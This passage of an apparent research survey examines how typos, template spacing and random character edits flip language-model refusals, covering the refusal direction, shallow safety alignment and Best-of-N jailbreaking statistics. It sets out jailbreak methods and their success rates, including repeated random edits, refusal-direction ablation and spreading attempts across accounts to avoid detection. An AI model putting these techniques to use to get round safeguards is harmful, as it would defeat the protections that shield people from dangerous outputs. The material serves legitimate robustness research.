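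Lin and colleagues see the added space mainly as a mistake an engineer could easily make when writing a template. It differs from a space that a user types at the end of a message, which comes before the closing markers and so isn't the last thing the model reads. Some software also strips typed spaces out. Salinas and Morstatter tested a typed space and found that it changed about 5% of answers on harmless tasks. Neither result shows how often a typed trailing space makes a current model answer a harmful request.

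### The first few tokens of the reply

Results like these fit the argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When the model begins with a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically, but little stops it from giving a harmful answer if it begins in some other way.

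Part of the evidence comes from base models, which have had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them, as judged by GPT-4. When it had to continue from a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training only has to make that beginning likely. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with one of two refusal openings.

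The team then compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token. They gave both models a harmful request and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, and measured how far their predictions for token k differed. If the trained model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the difference is

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

summed over all tokens v. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical. It was much larger at the first few positions than later on. When the team supplied more and more of the harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

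Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Later training rewards the model for its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it gets little training in stopping a harmful answer partway.

This would explain why changing only the layout can have such a large effect. In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, a two-point lead gave the refusal token an 88% chance at temperature 1. If a new layout lowers that token's score by three points, the chance falls to 27%. At temperature 0, the same shift would make the model switch from always refusing to always answering.

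Later work also suggests that a reply's opening matters. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started an Olmo base model's replies to unsafe requests with one of two versions of the same word, which differed in punctuation and spacing. The rate of harmful replies was 0.2% with one version and 42.4% with the other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested four open models with a defence that prompts them to assess each request before answering. Fewer than 0.6% of replies with a refusal phrase near the start went on to complete the harmful task.

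However, a different opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the added space almost completely changed MPT's most likely first tokens, but its rate of harmful replies rose by only six points. The account also explains little about why a particular layout changes the opening.

Newer training methods can extend safety beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues themselves made models more robust by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, its staged method suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, on average across three models. The first-tokens account may therefore describe the chat models of 2023 and early 2024 better than models trained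 with these newer methods.

Stock refusal phrases may also matter less than the account suggests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models from four families on safety replies that explained the problem with a request but didn't state a refusal. Harmful compliance did not rise consistently on any of the benchmarks. This only partly counts against the account, because explaining why a request is harmful also steers the reply from its first words.

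*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model can still detect harm well into writing a harmful answer. The signal of harm was weak in the ordinary tokens of the reply. It became much clearer when the researchers inserted the template markers that normally introduce the model's turn, and it grew stronger further into the reply. The markers therefore seem to affect more than the first few tokens, since inserting them at any point in an answer can bring out the model's assessment of the request.

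## What a small edit changes inside the model

A space added after the chat template is the last thing the model reads before it replies. Most typos come earlier, inside the user's message, so they can affect the reply only through how the model processes the text that follows.

### From characters to activations

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives each token's number instead of its letters. A common word such as "banana" often has its own token. The misspelling "bananna" probably doesn't, so the tokenizer builds it from pieces, perhaps "ban" and "anna". Capitals can also change the tokens. "Banana" may be a different token from "banana", and "BANANA" may split into "BAN" and "ANA". The splits vary between models, and some typos only replace one token with another.

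The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of "ban" and "anna" have little to do with fruit, so the model has to infer the intended word from context over many layers. Each layer updates the activation at every token in two steps. Attention adds information from that token and earlier ones, and then the layer processes each token separately. A typo can therefore affect the tokens after it but not those before it.

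*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified the 0.5% of neurons (the network's individual units) that responded most strongly to typos. Gemma 2 models had many in the earliest layers, where models join word pieces into words, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last layers. All the models had many in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. Models therefore seem to handle typos throughout the network rather than in a single spell-checking step.

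David and colleagues measured how far one typo shifts the activations. They took 100 harmless prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the activations with and without the typo. They used only typos that kept the number of tokens the same. If x is the original activation and x′ the new one, the angle θ between them is given by

cos θ = (x · x′) / (|x| |x′|).

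In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, a misspelling rotated the activation at the misspelled token by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, but hardly changed its length. An angle of 0° would mean that the activations with and without the misspelling point the same way, and 90° that they are perpendicular.

At the misspelled token, the rotation didn't shrink steadily in deeper layers, so the models don't seem to restore the original activation there. But about ten tokens later, the rotation was below 15% of its size at the typo. Each later token has its own embedding and draws on many other tokens, which dilutes the effect of one wrong letter.

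### Why the end of the message matters

The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the end of the prompt. A typo in the middle of a long message has mostly faded by then, but an edit to the last character has not. David and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the activation at the marker that closes the user's message:

| Edit | Distance from the marker | Rotation at the marker |
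|---|---|---|
| Missing space after punctuation | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 token | 26.4° |

For comparison, the average angle between unrelated prompts at this marker was 34.6°. Replacing one question mark with a slash therefore shifted the activation about three quarters as far as replacing the entire prompt. (The angle between unrelated prompts is fairly small, probably because they all end in the same marker.)

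The type of edit matters as well as its position. A full stop had less than a third of the effect of a slash in the same place. Edits also add up. The shift after a second typo was 1.6 to 2 times as large as with the first typo alone, which may be one reason most refusal flips occurred under the heavy dose of typos.

These measurements don't show that edits near the end cause more flips. The prompts were harmless, and a few more template tokens come between the closing marker and the reply, so the effect could fade before the reply starts. A direct test would move the same typo to different places in a harmful request and count refusals.

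A large rotation doesn't necessarily change the response either. David and colleagues give four examples from Llama 3.1 8B, all with short prompts:

| Request | Typos | Rotation at the end | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Light | 44.2° | Same answer, with the typo pointed out |
| Phishing email | Light | 31.6° | Identical refusal |
| Python sorting function | Heavy | 30.6° | Essentially the same code |
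| Entering a guarded building | Heavy | 45.8° | Refusal became partial help |

The first and last requests had almost the same rotation, but only the last led to a flip. Four examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the direction of the shift matters more than its size.

### The refusal direction

One direction has a particularly close link to refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens after the instruction. For each layer and token position they subtracted one average from the other:

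r = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions).

They then chose the r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the dot product r̂ · x measures how far an activation x points towards refusal.

To test whether this direction causes refusals, the team changed the models' activations along it while the models were running. Subtracting (r̂ · x) r̂ from every activation x removes the refusal component and leaves the rest unchanged. This made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

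A typo could therefore cause a flip by shifting the final activation along r̂. A rotation of θ moves an activation of length R by a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), so 26.4° moves it by about 46% of its length. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so if the movement were in a random direction, only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of it would typically lie along r̂. The refusal component would then change by about 0.7% of the activation's length. Real edits don't move activations at random, so the true figure could be much larger or smaller. Still, a change this small could help explain why most refusals survive a typo, and the exceptions may be requests the model was already close to answering.

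Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. David and colleagues leave the question of whether typos shift activations in a common direction to future work. Arditi and colleagues found that strings optimized to defeat refusals suppress the refusal direction, but these strings are very different from ordinary typos. A better test would use the method in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which measures how closely a prompt's activation aligns with the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Comparing clean and misspelled versions of the same harmful requests would show whether this alignment falls when typos make the model comply instead of refuse.

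*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, rather than a single shared one. Pushing activations along any of them had a similar effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions raised refusal rates most in a Llama model and least in a Gemma model. The same typo might therefore have different effects in different models, even if it moved their activations equally far.

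### Does safety training generalize less far than comprehension?

The refusal direction describes how a flip might happen, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offer an influential explanation in *Jailbroken* of why safety training leaves models open to it. A model first learns from an enormous range of text, including misspellings, code and unusual formats, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered, and answer it as it would any other request. They call this mismatched generalization. Their main example was Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from 2023, could follow requests encoded in it but did not reliably refuse the harmful ones.

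The account fits several results on surface edits. These edits affect a model's response more than its comprehension. Llama 3.1 8B understood nearly all the harmful requests with heavy typos but often responded to them differently. Unusual inputs tend to have larger effects than familiar ones. Misspellings had only a small average effect in SORRY-Bench, whereas refusal rates fell sharply when the chat template's closing markers were missing.

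The generalization gap is less able to explain flips from compliance to refusal. The flips that David and colleagues counted were split almost evenly between the two directions, but nearly all should be towards compliance if typos simply took requests outside the range of safety training. A simpler explanation for ordinary typos is that they shift the activation slightly, and requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance can cross it in either direction. The generalization gap seems to better explain large, one-sided changes, such as those from missing template markers.

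*Minionese* (2026) summarizes results from Zhao and colleagues as showing that a model may still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed the refusal. Zhao and colleagues, who also measured the effect of removing the closing markers, found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. Pushing activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions also had opposite effects in a task designed to separate the two.

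Edits to the harmful words in a request may also make the model less able to recognize it as harmful. David and colleagues cite an experiment in which such edits cut the accuracy of probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, from about 95% to 80% in four models. This is only weak evidence, because a probe trained on clean text can fail on a misspelled request that the model still recognizes as harmful.

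Wei and colleagues describe a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. This could explain why demanding a certain opening or format can suppress refusals, but it doesn't explain the effect of a typo, which adds no instruction.

### Predicting which variants succeed

If an edit works by shifting activations in a particular direction, there should be some pattern in which variants succeed. Some evidence seems to contradict this. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models many randomly edited versions of harmful requests, then gave the models lists of the variants that had worked and those that had failed, and asked them to describe each list. The descriptions revealed no significant difference between the two. The team also found no clear relationship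 between the edits and the content of the requests.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, could predict much of the difference in harmful response rates between variants of a request before the model generated any text. The main test used Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from 2024, with 60 harmful requests and 1,000 responses to each variant. A probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether that variant would have a higher or lower harmful response rate than other variants of the same request. Biroli first subtracted each request's average, so the probe's score did not depend on some requests drawing harmful responses more easily than others.

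On requests left out of its training, the probe explained 69% of the variation between variants, measured on a logarithmic scale (an R² of 0.69). In similar tests of other safety-trained models, the best R² was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.70 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.19 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's low score is partly due to chance, because with 32 responses per variant even a perfect probe could have reached only about 0.44.

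Both findings can be true because the two teams looked for patterns in different places. A description in words can only pick up regularities in the text, such as a certain kind of typo or an edit to a certain word. The probe reads the result of the model's own processing, in which the same edit might have different effects in different requests. In Qwen 2.5 3B, R² rose from 0.24 at layer 4 to 0.67 at layer 31 of 36, so the information became much easier to read as the model processed the prompt. (It was zero at the embeddings, but this says little about the text, because the last token normally belongs to the chat template, which Biroli left unedited.)

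The probe also had much better data. Lists of single successes and failures could easily hide a real pattern, because a variant that succeeds once may usually fail. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful variants at temperature 1, they got harmful responses only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Suppose one variant has a 30% chance of success per attempt and another has 10%. With one attempt each, there is a 27% chance that only the better variant succeeds, a 7% chance that only the worse one does, and a 66% chance that both get the same result. After 1,000 attempts each, they would have about 300 and 100 successes, and the difference would be obvious.

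The direction that the probe found also affects the outcome. When Biroli adjusted the edits slightly to move the activation along this direction, the harmful rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. Moving the activation the opposite way reduced the rate to 2.2%, while larger adjustments in a random direction left it at about 6%. The adjusted edits differed from the originals by less than 2% of their size, so the two would be hard to tell apart by inspection.

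For the probe experiments, however, Biroli added random noise to the embeddings of the user's message instead of typing edits, which requires direct access to the model. Noise can shift every embedding slightly, while a typo replaces only a few tokens. Biroli also ran typed edits on Qwen 2.5 3B, but used them to check the statistical model of success rates, not to test the probe. The labels are another weakness, because a human check found that only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were harmful. The probe may therefore partly predict what triggers that judge. Repeating the test with typed edits and a stricter judge would show how far the result applies to the variants that Hughes and colleagues studied.

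## The best-of-N experiment

Anyone who can send a message to a model can change the characters in it. Hughes and colleagues measured how often people can get a harmful answer by doing this repeatedly. Their preprint came out in December 2024, so the results describe that year's models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How the experiment worked

The team took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright and those that come with a supporting text. For each attempt, the software made a new variant by randomly scrambling letters inside words, changing the case of letters and replacing some characters with others. The team kept the edits light enough that a person could still read the request.

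The model answered each variant at temperature 1, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. The software kept making new variants of a request until GPT-4o judged an answer harmful or the run reached 10,000 attempts.

A judge that reads thousands of responses will sometimes flag a harmless one. The team therefore excluded responses that were very short, mostly repeated the request or only tried to decode the scrambled text. People then reviewed every flagged response. They counted it as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even incomplete information, though the team describes most of the successes as comprehensive. When a reviewer rejected a flag, the request counted as a failure even though the run had ended with attempts left, so some of the final success rates are too low.

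The number of attempts a request needs depends partly on luck, so the team estimated the success rate at each N by shuffling each request's recorded attempts 100 times and averaging the results. This doesn't change the rate at 10,000 attempts, but it probably makes the rates at smaller N too high, because each run stopped at its first success. For example, a request that first succeeded on attempt 400 has a record of 399 failures and one success. After shuffling, the success falls within the first 100 attempts a quarter of the time, so the request adds a quarter of a success to the estimate for 100 attempts, although it added nothing in the actual run.

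A request that first succeeded on attempt n adds N/n to the estimate at any N below n, even though it had not succeeded by attempt N. A plain count of the requests that succeeded within N attempts avoids this overestimate. The gap between the estimate and the count equals the slope of the estimated curve against the natural logarithm of N, so the published figures allow a rough correction. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts, the gap is about 10 percentage points, which would lower the estimate from 41% to about 31%.

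### Results for text

The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer, as the team estimated it.

| Model | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | 18% | 42% | 64% |
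| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single attempt with the unedited wording succeeded for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is one of the 159, and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rise from 0.6% to 78% combines the effect of the edits with the effect of 10,000 attempts. (Resending the unedited requests also raised the success rate, but by much less.)

On most of the models, the early attempts produced the most answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, and the next 9,000 attempts added only 15. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same increases added 18 points and then 20, so its low success rate at 100 attempts is a poor guide to how well it resists a very persistent user. The team turned off Google's optional safety filter for the Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

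The preprint is slightly inconsistent about these results. In the text, every model is above 50%, and in a caption the minimum is 52%, but in the detailed results Gemini 1.5 Pro is at 49.7%, which matches 79 of 159 requests. The detailed results are more likely to be right because five of their six final percentages correspond to whole numbers of requests.

The experiment used only 159 requests, so the results would also vary with a different selection. The usual margin of error is about six points either way for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% and five for GPT-4o's 89%. The error bars in the preprint don't include this variation, because they come from shuffling the attempts on the same requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that test sets across the field are too small to give reliable results. The 11-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably real, but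 the two- or three-point gap between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus could easily be chance.

### Models with added defences

The team also tested two versions of Llama 3 with extra protection. The first used circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Random edits got harmful answers to 52% of requests from this model within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% from an ordinary Llama model of the same size. (The preprint calls the ordinary model Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another.)

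The second was Cygnet, a hosted model from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other defences the company hasn't disclosed. The standard edits succeeded on only 5% of requests in 6,000 attempts. The rate rose after the team added a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, to change how the model wrote its replies. The preprint's text gives the new rate as 67%, while a caption gives 86%. The lower figure seems safer because the text repeats it several times. However, the 5% rate is the right one to compare with the other models, because the system prompt does more than edit the characters of a request.

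The higher rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. About 90% of the responses that the judge marked as harmful contained a notice that Cygnet's safeguard had cut them off. The safeguard did so only after the model had given some harmful information.

### Some requests are harder on every model

For each model, the team ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed to succeed, with those that never succeeded tied for last. They compared the rankings across models with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For most pairs of models, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8.

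That is close to the highest agreement one could expect, because when the team repeated the whole experiment on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, the correlations between runs were only 0.78 and 0.86. The relative difficulty of requests was therefore almost as consistent between two different models as between runs of the same model.

Repeat runs differ because the number of attempts before a first success varies widely, even when the probability of success stays the same. If every attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, there is a 5% chance that the first success comes within five attempts and a 5% chance that it takes about 300 or more. The team saw the number of attempts for a single request range over several orders of magnitude across runs and models. One run therefore gives a poor estimate of how many attempts a particular request needs, though it ranks the requests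 fairly well.

The model with circuit breakers was an exception, and its correlations with the other models were 0.3 to 0.5. Its defence seems to work much better against some kinds of request than others.

These correlations mean that a success rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. A test set with more difficult requests would lower the rates for nearly every model, so a model that scores 50% on one set isn't necessarily safer than one that scores 80% on another. The correlations also fit Heverin's tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where the flips came from a minority of requests.

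### Images and audio

Random changes to images and audio also bypassed refusals. The team wrote each request as text in a picture and varied the font, size, colours and position. Within 7,200 attempts, this succeeded for 56% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 87% for typed requests. On the other models, the success rate for images ranged from 25% to 88%. For spoken requests, the team varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and success rates ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on DiVA, an open model. Success rates rose further when the team combined random edits with other known attacks.

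### The conference version and reasoning models

The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its abstract repeats the 89% and 78% figures, and Hughes and colleagues also describe the method as similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that two models in the o1 family resisted a variety of attacks better when they had more computing time to reason. In many cases the share of successful attempts fell towards zero, although there were important exceptions. This can be consistent with the best-of-N results, because even a large fall in the per-attempt probability can make little difference after enough attempts. Suppose extra reasoning cuts that probability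 from 1% to 0.1% for some request. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 10%, but over 10,000 attempts success is almost certain in both cases.

### Later tests

*Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026) is the clearest replication. It reproduced the three kinds of text edit on open models, using 100 HarmBench requests with 100 attempts each and a newer judge, GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
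|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 62% |

These figures avoid the original study's problem with shuffling because the attempts didn't stop at the first success. Success was also spread unevenly across requests. If every request had Gemma's average chance of 4.3% per attempt, about 99% would have succeeded at least once, but only 62% did. When a defence prompted each model to assess the request before answering, the same edits succeeded on 3% of requests for Llama and on none for the other two models.

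All three models date from 2024, so the replication confirms that the method works but not that it still works on newer models. Biroli's tests have the same limitation. They went up to 10,000 attempts, but on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly with noise in the embeddings. Biroli also set the noise strength to give each model a typical success rate of 1% to 5% per attempt, so the overall rates can't show which models are more robust.

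Promptfoo's *Best-of-N Risk Amplification*, a page from a company that makes software for testing AI applications, gives a success rate of 92.6% for random text edits after 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1 mini, a somewhat newer commercial model. GPT-4o mini reached 85% in the original experiment, but the two tests may have used different requests and judges. The 92.6% figure is also second-hand and may be a projection, because the page appears to summarize the study by Feng and colleagues, whose method can estimate results at 1,000 attempts from about 100.

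Published repeats of the experiment on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Developers may have run their own and described them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Without such results, the 89% and 78% figures describe only older models and are weak evidence of how often random edits would work on a current one.

### Is 10,000 attempts realistic?

The experiment treated every attempt as independent of the earlier ones, but in practice a provider can see what an account has sent. Thousands of garbled versions of one harmful request, nearly all of them refused, would be conspicuous. At one attempt a minute, 10,000 attempts would take about a week nonstop, which leaves the provider plenty of time to notice. A hundred attempts would take less than two hours.

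The team's estimates for smaller numbers of attempts suggest that if a provider had suspended accounts after 100 attempts at a request, success would have fallen from 78% to 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 50% to 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The true falls would probably be larger, because shuffling inflates the estimates for small numbers of attempts. After a rough correction for the shuffling, Claude 3 Opus would still have answered nearly half of the requests with a limit of 50 attempts. Blocking repeated attempts therefore helps most with models that already refuse reliably on each attempt.

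Cost would have been less of an obstacle. Hughes and colleagues put the total for GPT-4o, including the judge, at about $9 for 100 attempts and $866 for 10,000. These figures are rough because they rise in proportion to the number of attempts, even though a request needs no more attempts once it succeeds.

A search for identical messages would miss the repetition. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested a simple clean-up that removes differences in case, spacing and special characters, but the clean-up didn't merge any of the randomly edited variants because it left their letters scrambled. Comparing messages by meaning, or counting how often an account's requests are refused, would probably work better. Someone could spread the attempts over several accounts, though, which would make each account look less suspicious.

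Limits on individual accounts don't address the total number of attempts by all users. If a misspelled request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and a million people each send only one such request, about 100 of them would get a harmful answer.

People can run open models on their own computers, where no provider counts the attempts, so a budget of 10,000 is realistic. The budget matters less, though, because someone with full access to a model can remove most of its refusals directly, as Arditi and colleagues did by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations.

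## Separating the randomness of decoding from the effect of the edit

Each attempt in the best-of-N experiment combined a new random variant of the request with a newly sampled response. If the 400th attempt gets a harmful answer, that variant may have been unusually effective, or the model may answer the request once in a few hundred tries whatever the spelling. Typo tests have the same problem if they sample only one response for the clean prompt and one for the misspelled prompt.

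### How often refusals change with no edit at all

Larsen's test of 876 unedited prompts measures this background noise. The table shows the share of prompts whose responses received more than one of the three labels from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, across the five responses at each temperature and across all 20.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | All 20 responses |
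|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

(The 32% given earlier for Llama comes from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B.) The last column is higher partly because 20 responses have more chances to differ than five. Flip rates are therefore comparable only between tests that collect the same number of responses per prompt.

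More flips don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly because the responses were less coherent.

The noise also depends on the topic of the request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A test without copyright requests, such as the best-of-N experiment, probably has less of this noise.

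### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt because the token scores change slightly from run to run. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

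A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces and computes them in parallel. The split can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a different split can change how the result is rounded. Larsen processed prompts in batches of 32 and considers this rounding the likely cause of the variation.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they change which token the model picks only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. A long response has many points where this can happen, and after the first different token, the model is continuing from different text. Most of these changes affect only the wording. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely gave five identical responses, but its labels changed for only 9.2% of prompts. A label flips only when there is a near tie at a point where the model is choosing between refusing and answering, often in the first few tokens.

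Some of the flips come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at temperature 1 and so could give the same text different labels. Among prompts with five identical greedy responses, it gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 Llama prompts and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on the other Qwen 2.5 prompts, it could account for about 50 of the 81.

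### Are the typo flips more than noise?

David and colleagues found that 9.2% of 294 pairs flipped after typos. That is within the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0 with no edits. The two rates measure different things, so this overlap doesn't show that the typos had no effect. Larsen used three labels and counted a prompt as flipped if its five responses did not all get the same one. David and colleagues compared only two responses and counted only changes between refusal and compliance.

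Larsen's figures allow a rough estimate of how often two greedy responses to the same prompt disagree. When five responses disagree, they usually split four to one or three to two. A four-to-one split means that four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and a three-to-two split means that six do. Larsen also reports the average size of the majority, which shows how common each split was. For Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label covered 98.5% of greedy responses on average. Together with the 5.1% flip rate, this implies a pairwise disagreement rate of about 2.5%. The same calculation gives about 2.4% for Gemma 3 12B, 4.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5.7% for Qwen3 8B. Merging the three labels into two could lower these figures but not raise them.

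David and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the 9.2% is probably above the noise. At temperature 1 it would be within the noise, because two responses to the same unedited prompt disagreed about 6% to 12% of the time.

Comparing the two doses of typos provides better evidence. Decoding noise should be about the same for both, but about 3% of pairs seem to have flipped with the light dose and about 15% with the heavy dose. The 3% could easily be noise, but the 15% is hard to explain unless the typos had an effect.

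All of this is indirect, because the two studies used different prompts, software and judges. A direct test only has to run every prompt twice. Let p₀ be the chance of a harmful answer to the clean prompt and p₁ the chance for the edited one. Then the probability that two responses disagree is

- p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) for one clean and one edited prompt;
- 2p₀(1 − p₀) for the clean prompt run twice;
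- 2p₁(1 − p₁) for the edited prompt run twice.

Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves (p₀ − p₁)². If this difference is near zero across the test set, the edits changed refusals little more than a rerun would have.

Measuring the randomness of decoding requires rerunning both the clean and the edited prompts, because an edit can make the response less predictable. If an edit raises the chance of a harmful answer from 0 to 10%, rerunning the clean prompt never changes the outcome, but two runs of the edited prompt have different outcomes 18% of the time.

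### Several variants and several responses to each

A test with many variants needs the same design on a larger scale. The experimenter makes several variants of each request and collects several responses to each variant and to the unedited prompt. The experimenter can then see how much of the variation within a single request comes from the edits.

Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Each variant has its own per-attempt probability p, and the average of p over all variants is m. The total variance of the scores is m(1 − m), and it splits into two parts:

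m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first part is the variation between responses to the same variant, which comes from decoding randomness and any noise from the judge. The second part is how much the variants differ, which is the effect of the edit.

For example, a request might have four equally common kinds of variant, with p equal to 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The average m is 0.15, so the total variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The values of p(1 − p) are 0, 0, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.085. The remaining 0.0425 is the variance of p, so the edits account for a third of the total and decoding for two thirds.

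Doubling each variance gives a flip rate, the probability that two independent responses disagree. In this example, two responses to the same variant disagree 17% of the time, and two responses to separately chosen variants disagree 25.5% of the time.

When harmful answers are rare, edits can account for little of the variance even if they greatly change the chance of getting one. If half the variants have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and half have a 1% chance, the choice of variant makes a tenfold difference. But it accounts for only about 0.4% of the variance, because nearly every attempt fails with either kind.

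### Correcting for few responses per variant

An experimenter has to estimate p from the K responses to each variant. The estimates vary by chance, which makes the variants look more different than they are. On average, this adds the decoding variance divided by K to the variance between variants. With five responses per variant, the estimates in the example would have a variance of 0.0425 + 0.085/5 = 0.0595, which is 40% too high. With one response per variant, the variance would be 0.1275, and all of the decoding randomness would look like an effect of the edits.

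The correction subtracts the expected contribution of chance. Call the measured share of harmful responses p̂. Then calculate

- S², the variance of p̂ across the variants;
- W, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) multiplied by K/(K − 1), which estimates the decoding variance.

The corrected estimate of the variance of p is S² − W/K.

Suppose four randomly chosen variants give 0, 0, 1 and 3 harmful answers in five attempts each, so the values of p̂ are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. S² is 0.08 (dividing by three, one less than the number of variants), and W is 0.125. The corrected variance is 0.08 − 0.125/5 = 0.055, so nearly a third of the observed variance between variants was due to chance.

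The corrected estimate can be negative if the edits have little effect. Keeping the negative values is better when averaging over many requests, because replacing them with zero would overstate the edits' effect. The correction also needs at least two responses per variant. The main best-of-N runs collected only one, so they can't separate the two sources of randomness.

### New variants compared with repeated samples

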